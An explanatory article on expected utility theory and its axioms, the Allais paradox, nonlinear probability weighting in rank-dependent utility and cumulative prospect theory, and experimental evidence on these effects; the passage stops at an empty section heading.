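# Nonlinear probability weighting, cardinal utility, and whether a single utility function exists

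## What does expected utility theory say, and what does it assume?

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and philosophy, of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent assigns each possible outcome a number, called its utility. To value an option, it multiplies each outcome's utility by its probability and adds up the products. It then picks the option with the highest total. Economists use the theory both to predict what people choose and to judge what they ought to choose. *Expected Utility Hypothesis* (Machina, 2008) describes it as the predominant model in both roles.

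The theory starts from preferences. An agent prefers A to B when it judges A more worth choosing, and it is indifferent when it judges the two equally good. The things it compares are lotteries. A lottery, or gamble, is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each: a raffle ticket might carry a 1 per cent chance of a bicycle, a 9 per cent chance of a book and a 90 per cent chance of nothing. A sure outcome counts as a lottery with a single entry. Suppose that lottery L yields outcomes x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, and let u be the agent's utility function, the rule that assigns a number to every outcome. The expected utility of L is

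EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and the agent prefers L to another lottery M exactly when EU(L) is greater than EU(M). But where do the utility numbers come from, and how much information do they carry?

### Ordinal and cardinal utility

If an agent can rank a finite set of options from worst to best, allowing ties, then we can always assign numbers to the options so that better options get higher numbers and tied options get equal ones. These numbers are called ordinal utilities. They represent only the order of the options, so any other numbers that preserve the order work equally well.

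Ordinal utilities can't be meaningfully averaged, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows. One lottery gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 2 and 4, and another gives an even chance of outcomes with utilities 0 and 5. The first has the higher average, 3 against 2.5. But if the numbers record only the order of the outcomes, 5 can be replaced with 10. The second lottery then has the higher average, 5 against 3, although nothing about the agent has changed.

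Averaging needs cardinal utility, meaning numbers whose differences can be compared and that are fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. The usual comparison is temperature, where converting Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. The step from 10°C to 20°C equals the step from 20°C to 30°C on both scales, since each step is 18 degrees in Fahrenheit. But it makes no sense to call 20°C twice as warm as 10°C, because the same temperatures are 68° and 50° in Fahrenheit.

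In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that utility might become measurable on a cardinal scale, as heat had. At first, people could say only that one body was warmer than another, and any numbers that rose with warmth would have served. Once they had thermometers, they had only a zero and a unit left to choose. Most economists of the time thought that utility, too, could only be ranked. The Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto had pointed out that a cardinal scale would follow if one could tell when two differences in utility were equal, but von Neumann and Morgenstern doubted that anyone could observe this directly.

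They used chance to compare differences in preference. Suppose a person prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and she can have either coffee or a coin flip between tea and milk. If she chooses the coffee, that is a reason to say that the improvement from milk to coffee is larger for her than the improvement from coffee to tea. She only has to state a preference, without saying how large either improvement is.

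### The four axioms

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences obey a few rules, or axioms, behaves as if maximising the average of some cardinal utility function. The wording below follows the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) and differs slightly from the original. L ≽ M means that the agent finds L at least as good as M, L ≻ M means that it prefers L to M, and L ∼ M means that it is indifferent between them. The expression pL + (1 − p)N means a lottery that yields L with probability p and N otherwise, where L and N may themselves be lotteries.

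Completeness is the assumption that of any two options, one is preferred or the agent is indifferent:

for all L and M, L ≽ M or M ≽ L.

Someone choosing between two investment portfolios can probably meet this demand. It is less clear that she can when choosing between two more people in the world learning to read and two more people living to sixty. If a preference is only a disposition to choose, completeness holds automatically, since a person who has to choose will choose something. If a preference is a judgement about which option is better, completeness can fail, because she may not have made one.

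Transitivity concerns three options at a time:

if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.

A person who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as milk, must like tea at least as much as milk. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) wrote that whenever he caught himself preferring f to g, g to h and h to f, he felt much as he did when he found that his beliefs contradicted one another, and he had no difficulty reversing one of the three preferences. Someone with such a cycle could also lose money, because she would trade h for g, trade g for f, and then pay a little to trade f for h, which is what she started with.

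Continuity is the assumption that a middling option is always exactly as good as some gamble between a better and a worse one:

if L ≽ M ≽ N, then there is a probability p such that M ∼ pL + (1 − p)N.

Let L be gaining $10, M the status quo and N death. Many people who would say that no chance of death, however small, is worth $10 would still cross a street to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped. Crossing a street carries a very small chance of death.

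The independence axiom is the rule that mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes which is preferred:

for every p greater than 0 and up to 1, L ≽ M if and only if pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N.

Suppose again that a person prefers tea to coffee. She will get milk if a coin lands tails, and if it lands heads she will get either tea or coffee, whichever she chose before the flip. Machina uses such a coin to give the usual argument for the axiom. Her choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and in that case she is in effect choosing between tea and coffee, so she should choose tea. The argument relies on the outcomes excluding one another. Butter can make bread more attractive because people eat them together, but nobody gets both the heads prize and the tails prize.

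Besides the four axioms, expected utility theory makes the technical assumption that the agent values a lottery whose prizes are lotteries the same as a one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities. For example, a 50% chance of getting a 50% chance of a prize is worth as much to the agent as a 25% chance of the prize.

### Building the utility function

The proof also provides a method for finding the utilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an agent choosing a holiday likes Amsterdam least, Bangkok more and Cardiff most. We assign Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff a utility of 1. We then offer the agent a choice between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until the agent is indifferent. Continuity guarantees that some chance will make the agent indifferent. If that chance is 3/4, then u(Bangkok)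 = 3/4. Decision theorists call this procedure the standard gamble.

With these three numbers one can rank any lotteries over the three cities. Let L give an 80 per cent chance of Bangkok and a 20 per cent chance of Amsterdam. Let M give a 50 per cent chance of Cardiff, 20 per cent of Bangkok and 30 per cent of Amsterdam. Then

EU(L) = 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.60

EU(M) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.65

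and the agent prefers M.

The preferences of an agent that obeys the axioms must agree with this sum. The agent is indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so by independence we can replace Bangkok with that gamble in any lottery. L then becomes a gamble with a 60 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 40 per cent chance of Amsterdam, and M becomes one with a 65 per cent chance of Cardiff and a 35 per cent chance of Amsterdam. Independence also implies that a higher chance of the best outcome is better when the only alternative is the worst, so the agent prefers the new M to the new L. By transitivity, it also prefers the original M to the original L. The expected utility of any lottery is thus the chance of the best outcome in an equally good gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

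If agents rank lotteries by average utility, their utility function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does a·u + b for any positive a and any b, but no other function does. Multiplying by 4 and adding 1 gives the three cities utilities of 1, 4 and 5, and M still beats L, by 3.6 to 3.4. Taking square roots instead gives 0, 0.87 and 1. The cities stay in the same order, but L now beats M, by 0.69 to 0.67. These utilities would fit a different person, who would give up Bangkok only for at least an 87 per cent chance of Cardiff. Utilities of this kind also can't be compared between people. Two travellers may both have utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1, though one has always dreamed of going to Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least.

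Expected utility is linear in the probabilities. Moving one percentage point of probability from Amsterdam to Cardiff adds 0.01 to expected utility, whether the chance of Cardiff was 0, 50 or 99 per cent before. The tradeoff between risks is also constant. Each point moved from Bangkok to Amsterdam lowers this agent's expected utility by 0.0075, and each point moved from Bangkok to Cardiff raises it by 0.0025, so three points moved to Cardiff always make up for one moved to Amsterdam. Machina calls linearity the primary empirical feature of the theory because many of the theory's testable predictions about behaviour follow from it.

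Von Neumann and Morgenstern were a little suspicious of how much they had proved, because a person might enjoy or dislike the mere act of taking a chance. They replied that they had practically defined utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate", and that within their axioms one could not formulate a separate utility of gambling without contradiction. They thought a more refined psychology might change this.

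### When the probabilities are unknown

Outside casinos, agents seldom know the probabilities, and Savage extended the theory to such cases. His agent chooses among acts, where an act assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. For example, a stroll without an umbrella is miserable if it rains and very comfortable if it does not. If preferences among acts satisfy his axioms, they determine a utility function, again up to zero and unit, and a unique probability function P that represents the agent's beliefs. The value of an act f is then the sum, over all states s, of u(f(s)) × P(s). Savage illustrates how choices might reveal beliefs with a man about to open two eggs, who will win a dollar if he names one that turns out to be good. If he names the brown egg, he presumably thinks it is more likely to be good than the other. The sure-thing principle is this theory's counterpart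 of independence. Savage's example is a businessman who would buy a property if he knew that the Republicans were going to win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew that the Democrats were going to win, so he should buy it without knowing. Formally, if two acts have the same outcome as each other whenever some event does not occur, the preference between them depends only on their outcomes when the event does occur, and changing the shared outcome does not change the preference.

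### Risk aversion as a curved utility function

The idea of averaging utilities is much older than the axioms. The accepted rule before the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli was to value a gamble at its average payout in money. *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1954), a translation of Bernoulli's 1738 Latin paper, gives a counterexample. A very poor man with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing might sensibly sell his ticket for 9,000, while a rich man would be unwise to refuse it at that price. Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has. Utility is then a logarithm of wealth, u(x) = log x, which rises ever more slowly as wealth grows.

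Bernoulli applied this to a fair bet. A man with 100 ducats stakes 50 on a coin toss, so he has an even chance of ending with 50 or 150. His average wealth is still 100, but his average utility is ½ log 50 + ½ log 150 = log √(50 × 150), or about log 87. The bet is as bad for him as a certain loss of more than 13 ducats. For a man with 200 ducats, the same stake is equivalent to a certain loss of a little over 6.

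A lottery's certainty equivalent is the sure sum that an agent finds just as good as the lottery, here 87 ducats. For a risk-averse agent, it is always below the average payout. In expected utility theory, this happens exactly when the utility function is concave, meaning that it bends downwards like the logarithm. An agent whose function bends upwards seeks risk. Economists measure the bend at wealth x by the Arrow–Pratt index, −u″(x)/u′(x). For Bernoulli's logarithm the index is 1/x, so the agent becomes less averse to a gamble of fixed size as wealth grows.

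Bernoulli used the same reasoning to explain insurance. A Petersburg merchant expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles. Five ships in every hundred are lost on the route, so the average loss is 500 rubles, but the insurer asks 800. With logarithmic utility, the merchant should buy the insurance if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles, and the insurer should sell it if he has more than about 14,243 rubles. Both then gain in expected utility. They agree on every probability, and their attitudes to risk differ only because their wealth puts them at different points on the utility curve.

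### Three challenges and the axioms

Because the theorem ties the formula to the axioms, anyone who rejects the formula must reject at least one axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Theories that weight probabilities nonlinearly drop independence. The main evidence for them is a pattern of choices that the French economist Maurice Allais published in 1953. Many people choose this way, and no expected utility function can reproduce the pattern. Defenders of these theories attribute part of the merchant's caution to the weight he gives the chance of shipwreck. Nonlinear weighting also changes the utilities inferred from choices. If an agent gives a 3/4 chance of the best outcome a weight of only 0.6, and is indifferent between that gamble and Bangkok, then Bangkok's utility is 0.6 rather than 0.75.

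One can accept all four axioms and the formula and still doubt that utility measures how much things matter to the agent. The doubt is about how to interpret the number, such as whether a utility of 3/4 for Bangkok means that the agent's desire for Bangkok is three quarters of the way from their desire for Amsterdam to their desire for Cardiff.

To claim that an agent may have no single utility function is mainly to deny completeness, although outcomes of infinite value would also rule out a single function by violating continuity. The theory's founders were less confident in completeness than many of their successors. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that it might be more realistic to allow that a person cannot rank some pairs of options, and thought that whether this is true of people deserved further study. They noted that a mathematical theory is possible without completeness, with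 utility as a list of numbers instead of a single number, but they did not develop it because they considered it more complicated and less satisfactory. Savage was also tempted to drop completeness, because people experience indecision. He guessed that doing so would lead nowhere, but added that only an enthusiastic exploration could settle the matter.

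## How does nonlinear probability weighting work?

Allais's evidence against the independence axiom is a pair of choices, the first between lotteries A and B and the second between lotteries C and D.

| Lottery | Nothing | $1 million | $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| B | 1% | 89% | 10% |
| C | 89% | 11% | 0% |
| D | 90% | 0% | 10% |

Many people prefer A to B, since they would rather not put a certain million at risk. Many of the same people prefer D to C, since chances of 10 and 11 per cent seem much alike and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million. No utility function fits both preferences. Write u(0), u(1) and u(5) for the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Someone who maximises expected utility prefers A to B only if

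u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.89u(1) + 0.01u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(1) from both sides leaves

0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0).

The same person prefers D to C only if

0.10u(5) + 0.90u(0) > 0.11u(1) + 0.89u(0),

and subtracting 0.89u(0) from both sides leaves

0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) > 0.11u(1).

The two results contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are. This is the Allais paradox.

Suppose each gamble is settled by drawing one of 100 numbered tickets. Ticket 1 pays $1 million under A and C, and nothing under B and D. Tickets 2 to 11 pay $1 million under A and C, and $5 million under B and D. Tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million under both A and B, and nothing under both C and D. By independence, tickets 12 to 100 can't affect the choice within either pair, so anyone who prefers A to B should also prefer C to D.

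Allais also described what economists call the common-ratio effect. In a version from *The Probability Weighting Function* (Prelec, 1998), a person prefers $100,000 for sure to a coin toss for $300,000, but prefers one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000. The second choice is the first with both probabilities divided by 500,000, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. Prelec compares this with the usual argument for a curved utility function, that going from $10 to $20 matters more than going from $1,000,010 to $1,000,020. Likewise, the gap between certainty and a coin toss seems large, while the gap between two chances in a million and one seems negligible, so perhaps the probability scale should be curved as well.

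### Weighting each probability separately

The obvious way to weight probabilities nonlinearly is to replace each probability p with a weight w(p) and value a lottery at the sum of w(p)u(x) over its outcomes. The weighting function w rises from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1. Psychologists were using this rule by the 1940s, but it leads to absurd choices.

A function from the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, illustrates the problem, although they themselves applied it in a different way, described below. The function is

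w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ),

and their median estimate of γ for gains was 0.61. This gives a 10 per cent chance a weight of about 0.186. Now take a lottery with ten equally likely prizes of $91, $92 and so on up to $100, and let utility equal money. The lottery's value is 0.186 × (91 + 92 + … + 100), or about $178. An agent who used this rule would turn down $100 for sure in favour of a lottery that can't pay more than $100.

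The choice violates stochastic dominance. One lottery dominates another if its chance of reaching any given level of outcome is at least as high, and its chance of reaching some level is higher. Hardly anyone defends choosing a dominated lottery.

Wakker (1989), in *Transforming Probabilities without Violating Stochastic Dominance*, traces the fault to what happens when two prizes become equal. Suppose a lottery gives a 10 per cent chance of $100, a 10 per cent chance of $99 and otherwise nothing. With the weights above, it is worth 0.186 × 199, or about $37. If the $99 prize is raised to $100, the lottery has a single prize with a 20 per cent chance. The weight of 20 per cent is only 0.261, so improving the prize by a dollar lowers the lottery's value by about $11, to $26. If a function instead gives the combined chance more weight than the two separate chances together, lowering a prize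 can make the lottery better. Every nonlinear weighting function has one of these problems for some pair of probabilities.

Rescaling the weights so that they add up to 1 does not help, since the value in this example would still fall, from about $38 to $30. Diecidue and Wakker (2001), in *On the Intuition of Rank-Dependent Utility*, prove more generally that if each weight depends only on its own probability, and the weights in every lottery add up to 1, then w(p) = p and the agent maximises expected utility. The weights must add up to 1 both in a lottery with chances p, q and 1 − p − q and in a lottery with chances p + q and 1 − p − q, so w(p) + w(q) = w(p + q). The only increasing function with w(1) = 1 that satisfies this for all p and q is w(p) = p.

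In the 1979 version of their prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky kept separate weights and dealt with the problem by assuming that people discard plainly dominated options before evaluating the rest. The economist John Quiggin looked for a rule that would not need this step. In *Production under uncertainty and choice under uncertainty*, Quiggin (2022) recalls that the economist Jagdish Handa published a theory with separate weights in 1977, and that many critics, including Quiggin, sent the journal comments about the dominance error. The journal printed only the one by Fishburn (1978), *On Handa's "New Theory of Cardinal Utility"*. Quiggin arrived at the rule that most later theories use while thinking about how to correct Handa's model.

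### Weighting the chance of doing at least this well

Quiggin proposed that an outcome's weight should depend on its rank as well as its probability. In his example, a worker's wage is equally likely to be any amount, to the cent, between $20,000.01 and $21,000.00, and the worker also has one chance in 100,000 of winning a job that pays $1 million a year. Each wage in that range is as unlikely as the million-dollar job, but it seems reasonable for the worker to treat the extreme outcome differently from a wage in the middle of the range.

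Quiggin (1982), in *A theory of anticipated utility*, presented the theory that economists now call rank-dependent utility. It applies w to the chance of getting a given outcome or anything better. Put the outcomes in order from the worst, x₁, to the best, xₙ. The value of the lottery, in the form used by Abdellaoui (2002), in *A Genuine Rank-Dependent Generalization of the Von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theorem*, is

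V = u(x₁) + w(P(at least x₂)) × (u(x₂) − u(x₁)) + … + w(P(at least xₙ)) × (u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)).

The agent is certain to get at least x₁, so it counts the utility of x₁ in full. For each better outcome, it then adds the increase in utility over the previous outcome, multiplied by the weighted probability of getting at least that outcome. If w(p) = p, the formula gives expected utility.

The lottery with prizes from $91 to $100 is now worth 91 + w(0.9) + w(0.8) + … + w(0.1), or about $94.88. This is a little below its average prize of $95.50 and below $100. The formula never values a dominated lottery above the one that dominates it, because a better chance of reaching some level can only raise the term for that level.

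The same formula can be written as a sum of weights times utilities. The weight of an outcome is w(chance of this outcome or better) − w(chance of something better). These weights add up to 1 in every lottery, because everything cancels except w(1) − w(0). Suppose w(p) = p² and a lottery gives equal chances of $10, $20 and $30. The best prize gets a weight of 1/9, the middle one 4/9 − 1/9 = 3/9, and the worst 1 − 4/9 = 5/9. If the $20 prize becomes $0, then $10 is no longer the worst outcome and its weight falls from 5/9 to 3/9, although its probability is still one third. Diecidue and Wakker explain this by saying that a pessimist pays most attention to the worst outcome, whatever it is.

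The theory uses the chance of doing at least this well, but it could equally use the chance of doing at most this well. As Wakker points out, an agent who uses w(p) in one version makes the same choices as an agent who uses 1 − w(1 − p) in the other. The original axioms forced w(½) to equal ½, which would rule out w(p) = p², and Quiggin's derivation of the formula from them contained mistakes. In *The Axiomatic Basis of Anticipated Utility*, Quiggin and Wakker (1994) showed that a minor change to the axioms was enough to repair the derivation.

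### The Allais choices with weighted probabilities

Let w(p) = p², and let the utilities of nothing, $1 million and $5 million be 0, 1 and 2. Lottery A pays $1 million for certain, so its value is 1. Lottery B gives a 99 per cent chance of at least $1 million and a 10 per cent chance of $5 million. The four values are

A = 1

B = w(0.99) × 1 + w(0.10) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901

C = w(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121

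D = w(0.10) × 2 = 0.02

and the agent prefers A to B and D to C, as many people do.

Choosing A instead of B raises the chance of getting at least $1 million from 99 to 100 per cent. Choosing C instead of D raises it from 10 to 11 per cent. In both cases the agent gives up a 10 per cent chance of moving up from $1 million to $5 million, and Abdellaoui uses this shared sacrifice as a measuring rod. If an agent refuses the sacrifice for a rise from 10 to 11 per cent but accepts it for a rise from 99 to 100, then

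w(1) − w(0.99) > w(0.11) − w(0.10).

With w(p) = p², the left side is 0.0199 and the right side is 0.0021. The sacrifice is worth 0.01 here, which lies between them. Under expected utility theory, both sides equal 0.01, so no value can lie between them.

The weights alone do not guarantee the Allais pattern, because the size of the sacrifice depends on utility. If $5 million had a utility of 4 rather than 2, the sacrifice would be worth 0.03 and the agent would choose B.

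### The shape of the weighting function

A weighting function that gets steeper as p rises, such as w(p) = p², is pessimistic, meaning that it shifts weight from good outcomes to bad ones. If each extra dollar adds the same utility, an agent with w(p) = p² values an even chance of $100 or nothing at only $25. An economist who assumed expected utility would explain the same valuation by a concave utility function, and would conclude that $25 lies halfway in utility between nothing and $100. In the most pessimistic case, w(p) is 0 for every p below 1, and the agent values each lottery at the utility of its worst outcome. A function that gets flatter as p rises is optimistic and shifts weight towards good outcomes.

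Tversky and Kahneman's function is optimistic at low probabilities and pessimistic at high ones. Economists call this shape an inverse S. Prelec proposed another function of the same shape:

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α), with α between 0 and 1.

When α = 1, the function is w(p) = p, and the curve bends more as α falls. For every α below 1, the curve crosses the line w(p) = p at p = 1/e, or about 37 per cent, and has a slope of α there. Adding a second parameter, β, to give w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α) lets the crossing point move. The table shows the weights for some typical parameter values.

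| Probability | Tversky–Kahneman, γ = 0.61 | Prelec, α = 0.65 | w(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.055 | 0.067 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.186 | 0.179 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.421 | 0.455 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.712 | 0.793 | 0.81 |
| 99% | 0.912 | 0.951 | 0.980 |

Tversky and Kahneman explain the inverse S by diminishing sensitivity, meaning that people notice a change in probability less the further it is from impossibility or certainty. In their function, raising a probability from 0 to 10 per cent adds 0.186 to its decision weight, and raising it from 90 to 100 per cent adds 0.288, but raising it from 30 to 40 per cent adds only 0.052. They warn that behaviour near the two ends is erratic, since people may greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. They claim a good fit only between 5 and 95 per cent, so the first and last rows of their column are extrapolations.

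Under rank dependence, an inverse S gives extra weight to the best and worst outcomes at the expense of those in the middle. This can explain why the same person buys both lottery tickets and insurance, which is hard to explain with a utility function that bends the same way throughout. Bernoulli's merchant, for example, has a 5 per cent chance of losing a cargo worth 10,000 rubles and can insure it for 800. If his utility equals money and he has Tversky and Kahneman's weights for gains, the chance of keeping the cargo has a weight of w(0.95) = 0.793. The uninsured cargo is then worth about 7,930 rubles to him, so he would pay up to about 2,070 to insure it. He would also pay up to about 1,320 rubles for a 5 per cent chance of winning 10,000, because w(0.05) = 0.132. Both amounts are more than 500 rubles, which is the average loss on the cargo and the average win from the lottery.

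Prelec derived his function from an assumption about repeated chances, which he called compound invariance. Suppose someone is indifferent between $10,000 for sure and a 1/2 chance of $30,000, and also between a 1/2 chance of $10,000 and a 1/6 chance of $30,000. (Under expected utility, the 1/6 would have to be 1/4.) If each prize instead requires two wins in a row, the chances are squared, so 1/2 becomes 1/4 and 1/6 becomes 1/36. Let $x be the sure amount this person finds as good as a 1/4 chance of $30,000. Under compound invariance, they will also find a 1/4 chance of $x as good as a 1/36 chance of $30,000. Prelec's functions have this property because raising p to the power N multiplies the logarithm of its weight by N^α, whatever p is.

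Nonlinear probability weights also account for the common-ratio effect. With α = 0.65, certainty has about 2.2 times the weight of a 50% chance, while two chances in a million have only about 1.2 times the weight of one. An agent for whom $300,000 has between 1.2 and 2.2 times the utility of $100,000 will therefore prefer a sure $100,000 to a 50% chance of $300,000, but prefer one chance in a million of $300,000 to two chances in a million of $100,000.

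### What replaces the independence axiom

Rank-dependent utility keeps completeness, transitivity and continuity, but limits independence to cases in which the ranking of outcomes stays the same. Two lotteries are comonotonic, short for "common monotonic", if they never rank two events in opposite ways. For example, if one lottery pays more on ticket 5 than on ticket 60, the other must pay at least as much on ticket 5 as on ticket 60. Under comonotonic independence, changing an outcome that two lotteries share never changes the preference between them, provided that all the lotteries, before and after the change, are comonotonic with one another.

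In the Allais choices, the shared outcome is the prize on tickets 12 to 100. B pays $1 million on these tickets and nothing on ticket 1, while C does the reverse. B and C therefore rank these tickets in opposite orders, so the rule does not apply and the agent is free to prefer A to B and D to C.

Suppose instead that the shared prize rose from $5 million to $10 million. In all four resulting lotteries, tickets 12 to 100 pay at least as much as tickets 2 to 11, which pay at least as much as ticket 1. The rule therefore applies, and the rise can't reverse the preference. In the formula, the step from $5 million to $10 million has the same weight, w(0.89), in both lotteries being compared, so it adds the same amount to both values.

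Wakker (1996) showed in *The sure-thing principle and the comonotonic sure-thing principle* that this restriction is the exact difference between the two theories. In every version of rank-dependent utility that had been axiomatised by then, an agent that obeys Savage's sure-thing principle without the restriction must maximise expected utility. The result requires a rich enough set of outcomes or events. Wakker constructed a case with five states and two outcomes in which an agent satisfies the full principle but no expected utility function represents its preferences.

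Abdellaoui's axioms replace independence with stochastic dominance and a consistency condition, neither of which mentions comonotonicity. The consistency condition applies to comparisons between changes in probability, such as a rise from 99 to 100 per cent and a rise from 10 to 11 per cent. If an agent's choices in one setting show that the first change matters more, their choices in another setting, with other prizes, must not show that the second matters more. An agent who meets this condition has a single weighting function for every kind of prize. Since the outcomes need not form a continuous scale such as money, the theory also covers choices among cars or states of health.

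### Gains, losses and cumulative prospect theory

Tversky and Kahneman's cumulative prospect theory combines rank dependence with their earlier work. Unlike Quiggin's theory, it treats outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point, usually the status quo, and weights the two separately. Tversky and Kahneman proposed it as a description of how people choose, not a standard of rationality, whereas the philosopher Lara Buchak defends rank-dependent utility as a theory of rational choice.

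A function v gives the value of each gain or loss. Tversky and Kahneman used

v(x) = x^0.88 for gains, and v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses,

with median estimates for the numbers. The curve flattens in both directions, so the difference between $10 and $20 matters more than the difference between $110 and $120, whether one wins or loses the money. The factor of 2.25 expresses loss aversion: a loss counts for more than twice as much as an equal gain.

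Gains and losses also have separate weighting functions, w⁺ and w⁻. The weight of a gain is w⁺(chance of a gain at least this large) − w⁺(chance of a larger gain). The weight of a loss is w⁻(chance of a loss at least this large) − w⁻(chance of a larger loss). Both functions have the form given earlier, with γ = 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses.

Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the calculation with a die. If you roll an even number, you receive that many dollars, and if you roll an odd number, you pay that many. The table gives the value and weight of each result, using their median estimates.

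| Result | Value | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Win $6 | 4.84 | 0.239 |
| Win $4 | 3.39 | 0.097 |
| Win $2 | 1.84 | 0.085 |
| Lose $1 | −2.25 | 0.105 |
| Lose $3 | −5.92 | 0.119 |
| Lose $5 | −9.27 | 0.231 |

The chance of winning at least $4 is one third, which has a weight of 0.336. Subtracting 0.239, the weight of the one-sixth chance of winning $6, leaves 0.097 for the $4 prize. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the products gives 1.64 for the gains and −3.08 for the losses. The total is −1.44, so a typical person should refuse to play, although the game pays 50 cents on average. Without the factor of 2.25, the losses would come to only −1.37, and the person would accept. The six weights add up to about 0.87. They need not add up to 1 in a lottery with both gains and losses, because the weights for gains come from one function and the weights for losses from another.

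In plain rank-dependent utility, the weighting function w for good outcomes also determines the weights of bad ones. If an even chance of the better outcome has a weight of 0.42, an even chance of the worse outcome must have a weight of 0.58. Someone whose utility equals money would then take a sure gain of $50 over an even chance of $100, and would also accept a sure loss of $50 to avoid an even chance of losing $100. In cumulative prospect theory, an even chance of a loss has a weight of only 0.45, so the same person would rather gamble than accept the sure loss. At low probabilities the pattern reverses, because people overweight small chances of both gains and losses, which makes them seek risk with gains and avoid it with losses.

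Comonotonic independence still holds in this theory. Tversky and Kahneman add an axiom called double matching, under which two lotteries are equally good if their gains alone are equally good and their losses alone are equally good.

The theory permits the Allais choices but predicts them only for some parameter values. Tversky and Kahneman estimated theirs from gambles over hundreds of dollars. If we apply those estimates to millions, v makes $5 million worth 4.12 times as much as $1 million. Lottery D is still worth more than C, but B is worth 1.49 times as much as A, so a person with these parameters would choose B over the certain $1 million. With the same weights, that person would show the usual preference for A only if $5 million were worth less than 1.48 times as much as $1 million.

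## Do people really weight probabilities this way?

Experimenters have to test separately whether people violate expected utility theory, whether rank-dependent weights describe those violations, and whether people would stand by their choices once they understood them. Someone can violate the theory without weighting probabilities by rank, and someone who does weight them by rank may not want to.

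### Departures from expected utility

Tversky and Kahneman considered the fourfold pattern of attitudes to risk to be the most distinctive prediction of their 1992 theory. In this pattern, people seek risk when a gain is unlikely or a loss is likely, and avoid it when a gain is likely or a loss is unlikely. For example, someone may value a 10 per cent chance of $25 at more than its average payout of $2.50, but a 90 per cent chance of $25 at less than its average payout of $22.50.

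Researchers look for the pattern by asking people for the certainty equivalents of many gambles. Fehr-Duda and Epper (2012), in *Probability and Risk*, report two such data sets, one from students at two Swiss universities and one from a representative sample of German-speaking Swiss adults. All the gambles offered gains, with varying probabilities and prizes. In both groups, the median valuation was above the average payout when the better prize was unlikely, and below it when the better prize had a medium or high probability. This reversal appeared at many payoff levels, not just at the particular sums of money where a utility curve that bends upwards in some places and downwards in others could produce it. It is also visible in the raw valuations, so it doesn't depend on any formula for the weights.

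According to Data Colada, a blog on research methods, dozens and possibly hundreds of studies have replicated such patterns. But individuals differ a good deal. Fehr-Duda and Epper find that the two most common shapes for an individual's weighting function are the inverse S and a pessimistic curve that gets steeper throughout, like w(p) = p².

Allais's common-ratio effect has also held up with real and hypothetical rewards, small and large. In the version Fehr-Duda and Epper describe, most people take $1 million for sure over a 98 per cent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 0.98 per cent chance of $5 million to a 1 per cent chance of $1 million. They point out that most tests have included a sure option. The evidence that people put a special value on certainty is therefore much stronger than the evidence for a common-ratio effect between two risky options.

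Bernheim, Lucia and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Decisions Improvable*, measured the effect with small stakes among 999 people in the United States, recruited online. Participants chose between a sure sum and a chance of $30, with the sure sum always $1 above or below the gamble's average payout. In other tasks the experimenters divided both probabilities by five, so a choice between $16 for sure and a 50 per cent chance of $30 became a choice between a 20 per cent chance of $16 and a 10 per cent chance of $30. Two thirds of the participants had to write down the prizes and probabilities of both options just before each choice. They took the safe option 74 per cent of the time when it was certain, and 15 percentage points less often in the scaled-down tasks. The gap was 15 points where they had described the options correctly and 8 points where they had made an error, so it doesn't come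 from misreading the gambles.

Economists dispute whether a gap of this kind refutes expected utility. Bernheim and colleagues set that question aside and refer to work by McGranaghan and colleagues (2024). One difficulty is random error. Dividing both probabilities by five also divides the difference in expected utility by five, so a person whose errors stay the same size will choose more nearly at random. Suppose that the logarithm of the odds of choosing the safer option is proportional to the difference in expected utility. Someone who chooses it 74 per cent of the time in the original task will then choose it only 55 per cent of the time in the scaled-down one, a drop of 19 points without any probability weighting. Such errors can move a person's choices towards 50 per cent but not past it. They would not explain someone who, asked repeatedly, mostly took the sure $1 million and then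 mostly took the smaller chance of $5 million.

### Does rank matter?

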